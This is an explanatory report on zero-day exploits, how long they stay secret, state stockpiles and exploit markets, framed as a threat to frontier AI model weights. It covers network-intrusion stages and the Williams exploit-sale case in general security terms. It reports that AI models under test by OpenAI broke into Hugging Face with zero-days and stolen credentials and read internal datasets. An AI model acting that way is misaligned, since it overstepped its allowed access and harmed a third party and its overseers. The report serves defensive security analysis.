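# Zero-day exploits, exploit markets and state stockpiles as a risk to AI model weights

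## What a zero-day is and how it can lead to model weights

A zero-day is a flaw in software or hardware that the product's vendor does not yet know about. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to fix it. Because no patch exists, an attacker can use a zero-day even against an organisation that installs every update immediately. Spies, criminals and makers of commercial spyware all use zero-days. The companies that build the most advanced AI models are as exposed as anyone else, since they use ordinary operating systems, browsers and network equipment. They are also unusually attractive targets because they hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions.

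### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A web browser should display pages from strangers without letting those strangers control the computer. Suppose, though, that a programmer made a mistake in the code that decodes pictures, so that a malformed picture can make the browser run instructions hidden in the file. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is working code, or a method, that makes use of a vulnerability, such as a picture built to trigger this mistake. Once the browser's maker learns of the mistake, it corrects the code and sends users an update, called a patch.

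A zero-day is a flaw that neither the product's maker nor the wider security community knows about. The word also refers to an exploit that relies on such a flaw. Once a patch is released, the flaw is called an n-day, and attackers can still use it against machines that lack the update. Usage varies for flaws that are known but not yet patched, and some people still call them zero-days even if the maker has known for weeks. The definition in *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers flaws in hardware and firmware (the software built into a device) as well as in other software.

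Browser makers assume that such mistakes exist, so they confine each page to a compartment with very few rights. To read the user's documents, an attacker who controls the picture decoder needs a second exploit to break out of the compartment, and perhaps a third to gain administrator rights over the operating system. A sequence of exploits that each pass one barrier is called an exploit chain. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that used four zero-days against the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky.

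Most flaws are worth little to an attacker. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author said that a flaw's severity depends on what it lets attackers do and what they must already have in order to use it. Attackers being able to run any code they like is about the worst outcome. A flaw that works only for someone already logged in is less severe than one that anybody on the internet can trigger. RAND counted almost 30,000 vulnerabilities, reported over about a decade, that scored 9 or more out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Attackers use far fewer. A crowdsourced database listed at least 186 flaws discovered in 2022 that attackers had exploited.

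### Why one copy of the weights is enough

Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its time, fill terabytes of storage. RAND chose to study weights rather than source code or training data because they combine the results of everything expensive about the model: the computing power, the data and the unpublished improvements to the training method. Its report cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

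Stealing the weights also removes the owner's controls. A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask and cut off the dangerous ones, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's machines. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief can also remove the refusals trained into the model with some further training. Because the thief takes only a copy, the owner may not notice the theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on the theft of research ideas, that a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training technique is useful only to a group with the computers and engineers to apply it.

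A thief who has the weights still needs hardware big enough to run the model, people who know how to set it up, and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from the weights. These requirements might well delay a lone hacker but would not delay an intelligence service for long.

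A stolen model may soon be outdated, because its developer will have a better one. Nevo said that how much this matters depends on the worry. In a race between countries, an ageing model loses value, although the theft could still save the thief years. If the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, a better model elsewhere does not make the stolen one less dangerous.

The weights of two fairly capable models have already leaked: Meta's first Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak involved a zero-day. Both companies had shared copies rather freely, and in each case someone with a copy posted it online. The leaks show that no one can recall weights once they are public.

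### RAND's attackers, attack vectors and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from the 2024 report. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords and keys
- undermining the access control system itself
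- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software
- nontrivial access to data or networks, for instance by wiretap
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

The term "zero-day" appears in only two of the 38 vectors, both in the first category. But several others can also involve unknown flaws, because access control systems and machine-learning tools are software too.

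The report also sorts attacking operations into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to thwart it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep both scales.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
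| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most of their standard operations |
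| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

The assurance gets weaker down the last column, and the wording for SL5 gives almost no assurance, because of how RAND built the framework.

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. The team also drew on published literature. It listed an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several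 experts reported cases that never became public. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, and debated the scores in workshops. The framework introduces a defence against a vector at the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1 for that vector.

The scores pool the experts' judgements into what the report calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, rather than an average. They are for attacks on an ordinary technology company with only SL1 protection, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, even if it does not reach them. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an attack would succeed against a well-defended AI laboratory. The experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks by the weaker classes of attacker and much less about those by OC4 and OC5, where most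 of the evidence is secret. RAND suspects that its scores are too low, because the public record includes only detected operations.

### Four ways to run unauthorised code

Running unauthorised code means making a machine carry out an attacker's commands. RAND divides this category into four attack vectors, ordered roughly from easiest and least valuable to hardest and most valuable.

The easiest method is to attack machines whose owners have not installed an existing patch. Careful organisations can be exposed too. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on one employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware had reportedly made $5.9 million by 2018 using flaws first identified between 2010 and 2012.

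The next category is flaws that are public but that the vendor has not fixed, or has fixed only in part. Prompt updating does not help against them. Microsoft took months to properly fix a flaw called ProxyNotShell while attackers were exploiting it on a large scale. Some flaws remain unfixed for reasons other than one company's slowness. Spectre and Meltdown exploit the way modern processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, and researchers have kept finding related flaws. PixieFail is a set of flaws in start-up software that many manufacturers share. Each manufacturer had to produce its own fix, and the flaws were made public before all of them had done so.

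The third is finding or buying an individual zero-day. Zero-days are not rare, as defenders detect dozens that have been exploited each year. RAND cited an average of 30 a year since 2014 from one Google list. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Better detection or different counting methods may explain some of the difference from RAND's figure. All of these numbers are minimums, because they exclude zero-days that no defender has noticed.

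The fourth vector, direct access to zero-days at scale, is available mainly to states. A government can learn about flaws that others have found before patches are released, either because the law entitles it to the reports or because its hackers have broken into the channels used to send them. RAND lists this vector separately because an attacker with 50 zero-days poses a different kind of problem from an attacker with 2. It was among the vectors on which the experts disagreed most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues otherwise borrow heavily from RAND's list, but they include the first three vectors and omit this one.

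Across all four vectors, attackers can search for vulnerabilities in two ways. For target-specific vulnerabilities, the attacker picks a victim, works out what software it runs, and then looks for a flaw in that software. For ubiquitous vulnerabilities, the attacker starts with software that nearly everyone uses and counts on the victim using it too. The distinction depends more on the order of these steps than on how widely the product is used. RAND, for example, classifies Operation Triangulation as a target-specific attack even though it targeted iPhones, which are very common.

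Flaws in widely used software are harder to find because more people are looking for them, but a state can spread the cost of an exploit over many operations and may already have paid for it by the time it targets an AI company. Each use, however, gives defenders a chance to spot the flaw and end its usefulness everywhere. A flaw in a niche product that only one company runs is easier to find, and losing it matters less to the attacker. AI developers run a lot of niche software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that machine-learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure", with AI-chip firmware that usually nobody audits and training tools that pull in large collections of outside code.

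### From the network's edge to the weights

If a developer keeps its weights on servers with no direct connection to the public internet, an outsider has to reach them in stages. A zero-day is one way to get through a stage, but it is rarely the cheapest.

The first stage is the edge of the network, such as the VPN gateway through which employees connect from home. It has to accept traffic from the internet, so anyone can probe it. If the company is behind on updates, an n-day is enough. If an employee has entered a password on a fake login page, the attacker may be able to log in with it. The usual second check, such as a code from a phone, is weaker than it looks, since RAND found a phishing service that bypasses it offered for $400 a month. The attacker needs a zero-day when the device is up to date and securely configured, and staff log in with hardware keys that resist phishing.

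Espionage groups seem willing to use zero-days against companies' network equipment. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, reported that 43 of the 90 zero-days in Google's count for 2025 hit enterprise technology, a record share, and that state attackers mainly targeted edge devices and security appliances. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a likely reason: VPN devices and routers typically lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so intruders there have a good chance of going unnoticed.

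From the gateway, the attacker needs to reach an internal server, perhaps one that stores code or manages other machines. The attacker could get in through a zero-day in that server's software, a wrong setting, or a key that a programmer left in a shared file. RAND cites a count in which 5.5 of every 1,000 code contributions on GitHub, the code-hosting site, contained an unprotected secret of this sort. In the attack on the Sands casino company, hackers got into a poorly protected test server and found a senior engineer's credentials, which gave them access to the rest of the network.

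The third stage is gaining an administrator's rights, which the Sands case already illustrates. An exploit against the operating system can give an ordinary account these rights, but logging in with a real administrator's credentials provides the same access and looks more natural in the logs.

The attacker's remaining work depends on how the developer stores its weights. If administrators can read the files, the attacker now can too, and needs no further exploit. If the weights sit behind a restricted interface that answers queries without releasing the files, the attacker needs a flaw in that interface or in the hardware beneath it. The interface is probably specialised software that few outsiders have examined, so a target-specific zero-day may be the only way in, unless a research team keeps a second copy somewhere less protected. That lapse is common enough that RAND lists it as a separate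 attack vector. The attacker must then transfer the files out. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours, which gives the defenders some chance of noticing. RAND's higher security levels add further barriers and isolation at these last stages.

No publicly known intrusion has followed this route all the way to a frontier model's weights, but one closely matches the early stages. In April 2024 the American research organisation MITRE disclosed an intrusion into one of its research networks, which it attributed to a Chinese state adversary. According to MITRE (2024), the intruders used two zero-days in a VPN product to get past multifactor authentication, then moved through the internal network with a compromised administrator account.

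A similar incident occurred at Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder entered through flaws in the system for processing datasets, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that the intruder had read some internal datasets, but it found no tampering with the public models it hosts. The intruder was a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they used both zero-days and stolen credentials.

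## How zero-days are found and how long they stay secret

To hold a zero-day, an attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit for it and keep the exploit working until someone else discovers the flaw or the vendor happens to remove it. Few outsiders have seen records of this work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) draws on the files of one private research group and is still the main public source on how long zero-days last. Its data end in 2016 and those of the later studies end by 2022, so all of these lifetimes predate the large-scale discovery of flaws by AI.

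### From a target to a working exploit

Researchers start by choosing what to attack. A customer may name a particular program and configuration, or name an organisation and let the researchers decide how to get in. Often the customer says very little, because a detailed request would reveal the operation, and the researchers have to guess what will sell. One team told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its finished exploits never went to a customer, while another said that 99 percent did.

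The team then has to get the product and set up a working copy with its databases and supporting servers, which can easily take a month. Consultants who test a company's security skip this step because the customer already has everything running. At one firm, consultants found more zero-days than the research staff did, often in specialised business software.

Researchers look for flaws in three main ways. Code review means reading the program's source code for mistakes. It can take days or months, but a patient reader can find flaws deep in complicated code. Fuzzing automates the search with a tool that feeds the program large amounts of malformed input and records what makes it crash. Once somebody has adapted the tool to the product, it may produce a crash within seconds, though usually from a mistake near the surface. Ablon and Bogart cite an experiment in which researchers planted flaws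 in a product and fuzzers found less than 2 percent of them. When the vendor keeps its source code secret, researchers use reverse engineering, working backwards from the finished program to see how it operates.

The group's files did not record search times, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals how long searches take. One company's searches averaged about a month and rarely took more than two. Another estimated two to three weeks. A flaw in the kernel, the core of an operating system, often takes at least three or four weeks to find. Searches go fastest in new, small or obscure products, where nobody has yet found the easy flaws. A team that finds nothing usually passes the product to a colleague and gives up after three months at most, although one team had been studying the same product for 18 months.

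After finding a crash, the researcher traces it to the faulty code, works out how to trigger it every time, and writes a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is useful to an attacker on at least one version of the software. People who report flaws to vendors for a reward often stop here. Ablon and Bogart's interviewees gave estimates from under 1 percent to 50 percent for the share of crashes that lead to a usable exploit. Sometimes a second bug crashes the program before the first can be exploited. Some exploit developers have considered reporting the second bug to the vendor, so that fixing it would make the more valuable one usable.

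The exploit must also work on a machine that its developer has never seen. Some teams list the versions and configurations a target might have and test the exploit on each about 1,000 times. It can still fail in the field because the network is slow or a different language pack changes how the program arranges its memory. Failure matters most when it shuts down the program under attack, since the attacker may not get another try.

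Many exploits need more than one flaw. For example, operating systems shuffle the locations of code in memory to make attacks harder, so an exploit developer may need one flaw that leaks those locations and another that uses them. Chaining exploits also makes a reliable attack harder to build. If two exploits each work 90 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the pair works 81 percent of the time. A team that lacks one of the flaws it needs has to keep searching or buy from an outside seller.

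The vendor keeps changing the software after an exploit is built. A new release can move the vulnerable code, delete it or add a protection that the exploit cannot get past. Many exploit developers therefore retest their exploits against each release, and the work grows with the number of exploits and versions they support. If another team's exploit is published, developers also have to check whether their own exploits rely on the same parts.

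Building the exploit usually takes less time than finding the flaw. Ablon and Bogart measured how long 159 exploits took to go from discovery of the flaw to a fully working product, and found a median of 22 days. Developers finished 71 percent within 31 days and nearly a third within a week, but 10 percent took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955. The long cases can include months when nobody was working on them.

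Ablon and Bogart estimated that the labour for an exploit costs about $30,000, assuming a salary of $150,000, overheads of 40 percent, 30 days to find the flaw and 22 to exploit it. The estimate excludes the cost of a laboratory, later maintenance and searches that find nothing. One person working at that pace would finish seven exploits a year, but a team they interviewed said that each of its researchers delivered about four. At the same salary and overheads, that raises the labour cost to $52,500 per exploit. Either amount is small for an intelligence service, though the market price can be much higher. Skilled researchers are harder to find. Most of the estimates that Ablon and Bogart collected put the number of top-tier researchers between 300 and 3,000.

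### Where the figure of 6.9 years comes from

The research group, which Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to protect its identity, supplied data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Another 20 to 30 were too sensitive to include. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and many of its products went to governments, so Ablon and Bogart treat the collection as a rough stand-in for a sophisticated state's arsenal.

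For each exploit, three analysts took the discovery date from BUSBY's files. They then searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the wider web for signs that an outsider had published the flaw. Any public description counted as disclosure, even if its writer mistook the flaw for a harmless bug. By March 2016, outsiders had disclosed 75 of the flaws and BUSBY itself had disclosed 8. Another 66 were still secret and present in current software. Vendors had unknowingly removed 21 by rewriting the surrounding code. Thirteen were in products that no longer received updates, and the analysts could not determine the status of the remaining 24.

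The lifetime estimate is based on 127 exploits with a known discovery date whose flaws had either been disclosed by outsiders or not been disclosed at all. Only 63 of these flaws had become public. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive the study. Averaging only the 63 known lifetimes would have given too low an answer, because it would have left out the flaws that had lasted longest. In survival analysis, a flaw that was still secret after four years is counted as having lasted at least four years. By this estimate, a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 and three quarters within 9.53.

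The mean is harder to calculate because it depends on how long the last undisclosed flaws will stay secret. Ablon and Bogart therefore fitted an exponential model, which assumes that a flaw's chance of disclosure stays the same however old it is. The best-fitting disclosure rate was 0.145 a year. The mean lifetime in this model is one divided by the rate, or 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years.

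The famous number is partly an extrapolation, because only 21 flaws remained under observation after six years and only 7 after eight. The model also underestimates early disclosure. It implies that about 13 or 14 percent of flaws become public in their first year, but about 21 percent did. A newly found zero-day therefore had a fair chance of becoming public quickly, but one that stayed secret for the first year or two often remained secret for a long time.

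Ablon and Bogart found no reliable way to tell in advance which flaws would last. They compared types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, and types of exploit, and found no statistically significant differences. With 63 disclosures split among so many groups, though, only a large difference would have been significant. Nine of BUSBY's exploits came from outside researchers. Vendors removed two of them by rewriting code, and the other seven became public after 521 days on average. This seems to favor developing exploits in-house, as Ablon and Bogart suggest, but seven cases are weak evidence.

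The study's other well-known result is a rediscovery rate of 5.76 percent a year. Ablon and Bogart assumed that a holder removes disclosed flaws from its stock once a year, and took the median share of the stock that outsiders had disclosed each year. With removals every 90 days, the median was 0.87 percent per 90-day period. With no removals, the disclosed share reached about 40 percent of the collection over the full 14 years.

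The 5.76 percent figure seems inconsistent with a lifetime of 6.9 years. If a stockpile lost 5.76 percent of its flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. The results probably differ because the two calculations treat the data differently. The 5.76 percent figure is a median, which a few years of very high losses would barely change, and the standard deviation, 6.79 points, was larger than the median itself. The yearly calculation also includes exploits that the survival analysis leaves out, such as those lost to rewritten code. The survival result is the better one for estimating the size of a stockpile.

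These findings come from one group's collection, the work of 23 researchers. Three of them produced 92 of the exploits, and one of those three worked only on Linux. The lifetimes therefore partly reflect how good a few people were at finding flaws that others missed. The exploits that were too sensitive to include came mostly from the later years. A flaw that looked secret to the analysts may not have been exclusive to BUSBY, because another government could have found it and kept it secret. Ablon and Bogart warn against applying the results to collections unlike this one.

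### Why another study found more rediscovery

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris measured rediscovery using the reports that software makers receive. They gathered 2,679 records of mostly severe flaws in four open-source products and found that 12.7 percent of the flaws had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for the Android phone system and 3.5 percent (two of 57 flaws) for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

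These numbers come from a revised version. Herr and colleagues originally relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked reports as duplicates, but some of those reports came from the same person or from Google's own automatic fuzzing system. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. They also removed a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of secret US government flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders detect each year. They accepted that nobody outside government knows how those flaws differ from ordinary ones.

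These results differ most from BUSBY's over short periods. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws. Ablon and Bogart's 90-day figure for BUSBY was below 1 percent.

Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaws each study covered. The Herr dataset included only flaws that somebody had found and reported to the vendor, so it left out any flaw so obscure that one specialist found it and kept it secret. BUSBY's collection consisted of flaws that specialists had found and kept, and, as expected, other people found those less often. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, are consistent with this. Its researchers rediscovered 16.9 percent of flaws in the most severe class and 28.1 percent in the next.

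The studies also counted different pairs of finders. Herr and colleagues counted any two, including Google's fuzzing system and an outside volunteer. Ablon and Bogart counted only cases where someone publicly disclosed a flaw that one private group had already found. Many researchers study browsers and phones, and many of them use the same tools and hope for the same rewards, so we should expect them to find the same flaws often. About 60 percent of the flaws in BUSBY's data were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, though there was no visible difference in lifetime between open-source and closed-source flaws.

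The studies also measured rediscovery over different periods. Herr and colleagues started at the first report to the vendor, and in practice their period ended when a patch came out, since there is little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month. Their result is therefore closer to the share of flaws that two people find before the patch than to an annual rate that would apply again the next year. In the BUSBY data, the period started with a private discovery and could last a decade.

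The gap is narrower than the 5.76 percent median makes it look. The Herr results are two to four times that median, but about 21 percent of the flaws in Ablon and Bogart's survival analysis became public in their first year, which is close to the Android figure.

Herr and colleagues' count of rediscovered flaws has errors in both directions. It misses rediscoveries by criminals and spies, who do not file reports, and those that vendors failed to record. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them. The count also includes some duplicates that were not really independent, because researchers watch where their rivals are finding flaws and look in the same place. Some people also submit the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards.

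The BUSBY data are probably the better guide for a state that picks its flaws carefully. A browser flaw found by a routine fuzzing run is more like the ones in *Taking Stock*, and someone else will probably find it within weeks. Neither study measured how often two intelligence services find the same flaw, which is the number a government would most like to know when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.

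### Lifespans by type of software

Neither dataset has much information on VPN gateways, mail servers or firewalls. A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, covers some of them. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues assembled 233 flaws from 2014 to 2022 to help the US Marine Corps estimate the cost of keeping a supply of working cyber weapons. Most of the flaws were zero-days that attackers had exploited.

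| Type of software | Flaws | Median lifespan (days) | Mean lifespan (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise IT infrastructure, such as mail servers and routers | 10 | 510 | 1,115 |
| Home routers and connected devices | 8 | 1,169 | 1,078 |
| Enterprise security products, such as firewalls | 9 | 179 | 516 |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 | 268 |
| Internet services, including VPN services | 4 | 160 | 182 |
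| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 | 165 |
| Phones and mobile apps | 20 | 91 | 132 |
| Desktop software, including browsers | 98 | 63 | 126 |
| Web development software | 16 | 58 | 73 |

These lifespans are much shorter than 6.9 years, but they measure a different period. Nobody knew when the attackers had found each flaw, or in most cases when a programmer had introduced it, so Tierney and colleagues counted from the last major release before the flaw's discovery to the release of the patch. That can be too long, because an attacker may find a flaw years after the release, or too short, because the flaw may be older than that release. Products with frequent major releases will tend to get short lifespans whatever attackers do. The sample also leaves out any flaw that attackers have used for years without anyone noticing.

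The ranking is more informative than the number of days. Flaws in enterprise and home infrastructure lasted far longer than flaws in browsers and phones, and Tierney and colleagues found that most of these differences were statistically significant. But the enterprise figure rests on only ten flaws. Four were in Microsoft's Exchange mail server and lasted so long that Tierney and colleagues left them out of one chart to keep the rest readable. These long lifespans are why the mean is more than twice the median. There is some reason to think that flaws in an AI developer's network equipment outlast flaws in its employees' browsers, but the sample is too small and skewed to conclude that they last three years.

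### The size of a steady stockpile

Lifetimes matter because they determine how many zero-days pile up. Suppose that an agency acquires 10 a year and that each stays secret for 6.9 years on average. Over a century it acquires 1,000 zero-days, which between them provide 6,900 years of secrecy. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is 69 zero-days in hand at any given time. The general rule, a case of what queueing theorists call Little's law, is:

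**steady stockpile = acquisitions per year × mean private lifetime**

If the average lifetime were one year, the same 10 acquisitions a year would support a stockpile of only 10. The 6.9-year figure predates AI-driven discovery, so current lifetimes may well be shorter.

The formula needs the mean because the few flaws that last a very long time make up a large part of the stock. Using the median of 5.07 years would give 51, which is too low. Ablon and Bogart's confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years gives a stockpile of 54 to 88. An agency starting from nothing would take many years to build one that size. With a constant disclosure rate of 0.145 a year, it would hold about 36 zero-days after five years and 53 after ten.

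In practice, neither purchases nor losses are spread evenly over time. BUSBY found 24 of its flaws in 2008, 19 in 2009 and 29 in 2010. Losses can cluster even more, because researchers who read about a new flaw search the code around it. When people learned that Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, had used font-handling flaws, so many researchers searched font code that they nearly eliminated that class of flaw. Ablon and Bogart identified 24 BUSBY exploits whose flaws were close to ones others had published, and outsiders had disclosed 13 of the 24. This clustering does not change the long-run average, but a holder with 69 zero-days on paper could lose a large share of them in a month.

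Exploits can also stop working while the flaw stays secret. The 6.9-year figure excludes the 21 BUSBY exploits that vendors disabled by rewriting code, and it ignores new protections that block an exploit without fixing the flaw. There was roughly one rewrite for every three or four disclosures by outsiders. Counting the rewrites as losses might lower the mean to five or six years and the stockpile to between 50 and 60. Exploits disabled by a rewrite still work against targets that run the old version.

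A stockpile of 69 flaws gives its owner fewer than 69 ways into a particular company, because the flaws are spread over many products, some of which the company does not use, and a single break-in may need several of them in a chain.

A simulation by Tierney and colleagues shows how much lifetime matters to a buyer. Their notional programme acquired 20 capabilities a year for five years and aimed to have at least five working at all times. Three quarters were exploits, and the rest were tools for keeping and using access. In their sample, the average lifespan across all types of software was about 230 days, for which the formula gives a steady stock of 12 or 13. The simulated stock rose and fell with each year's deliveries but met the target, at an estimated cost of $125 million to $375 million, depending on the complexity of the capabilities and the lifespan data used. When they instead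 assumed that each capability would last only from one minor software update to the next, the programme had to buy twice as many to keep five working, and the highest cost estimate rose to about $625 million.

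## Who buys and sells exploits, and at what price

An organisation that cannot find enough zero-days itself can buy them. Researchers, brokers, spyware companies and criminals trade in exploits, and some publish price lists. Most published prices are offers, and records of completed sales are rare. The fullest record comes from the prosecution of Peter Williams, an executive who stole exploits from a US defence contractor and sold them to a Russian broker.

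### Where researchers can sell a flaw

A researcher who wants a flaw fixed can report it to the product's maker, and many makers pay a reward, or bounty. The researcher can also sell it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws in many companies' products and passes them to the makers. The programme belongs to TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a study of attacks on network equipment, acknowledges that the programme pays less than brokers, because brokers pay for a flaw that stays secret. In return for accepting less, the researcher gets public credit and knows that nobody will use the flaw for spying.

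Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, without telling the vendor. Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, sells to what it calls institutional clients. Operation Zero, in St Petersburg, advertises that it sells only to customers from non-NATO countries. Some brokers also refine exploits into finished products for intelligence and military agencies, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Other companies employ their own researchers and sell to governments directly.

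Spyware companies such as Israel's NSO Group sell software that infects a phone, collects its messages and sends them to the customer, who never has to handle the exploit. An agency with no exploit developers can therefore spy on phones, including those of an AI company's employees.

Criminal forums are the easiest market to enter and the least reliable, because sellers are anonymous and a cheated buyer cannot go to court. Some deals close in under six hours, according to a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE that Antipov described in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026).

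### The Williams case

Williams worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits only to the US government and close allies. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. By the time Trenchant made him general manager in October 2024, he had been selling its stolen products for two and a half years. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), lists eight trade secrets. He stole seven between April 2022 and June 2025 and passed on the eighth in the summer of 2025. The document identifies the buyer only as being in Russia, but the US Treasury later named the buyer as Operation Zero.

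Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Williams, who had legitimate access, copied the code to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or his employer, according to *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day. He then sent it to the broker under the name John Taylor. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it had Williams oversee the internal investigation. He signed another contract in June 2025, days before he met the FBI, and confessed in August.

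Williams signed a separate contract for each of the eight tools. The first was worth about $240,000, one in December 2023 was worth $2 million, and the one in June 2025 was worth $500,000. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia) puts the total value of the contracts at up to $4 million and the amount he received at $1.3 million. If the total was $4 million, the eight contracts averaged $500,000, and the five not listed here averaged about $250,000. He received an average of $162,500 per tool, though this figure may be too low because Zetter reports that the court papers describe payments of more than $1.3 million.

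Trenchant's loss is harder to establish. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives it as $35 million. Williams had told the FBI that two of the tools alone accounted for about that much. The judge first ordered him to pay $1.3 million in restitution. A later order added $10 million, Zero Day reported, but the total was still far below the $35 million prosecutors had requested. Trenchant's evidence about its losses remains under seal.

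The tools also spread beyond the original buyer. Williams admitted that he had recognised code held by a South Korean broker as code he had written and sold, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). He then sold the Russians at least one more tool. The Treasury says that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom the Treasury has not named. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the US attorney says that foreign hackers had "likely" used the exploits against many victims, but gives no examples.

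### How buyer and seller divide the risk

Exploits are hard to sell because a buyer cannot tell whether one works without seeing it, but may no longer need to pay for it after seeing how it works. Customers usually cannot inspect an exploit before buying it, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), an essay from the New York security firm Margin Research. An exploit can also lose value while it remains unsold.

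Operation Zero put most of this risk on the seller. Williams had to deliver the code first, and the broker paid the initial instalment only after confirming that it worked. Further payments depended on the exploit continuing to work. Under the June 2025 contract, he would receive $300,000 at first and two later payments of $100,000, the last due in September. Another contract required him to keep the exploit working for at least three months, at $10,000 a month.

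These terms act as a warranty. If a patch disables the exploit and the seller cannot repair it, the buyer keeps the unpaid part of the price. Holding back 40 percent seems excessive for that risk alone, since Ablon and Bogart's data suggest that outsiders disclose only a small share of flaws within three months. Delayed payment probably also gives the seller a reason to keep supporting the exploit and not to sell the same flaw to someone careless. But the risk of losing a flaw early is growing, because AI models now search the most popular products for flaws. D'Antoine calls a zero-day in such a product a "half-day", since a buyer must assume it will not last long.

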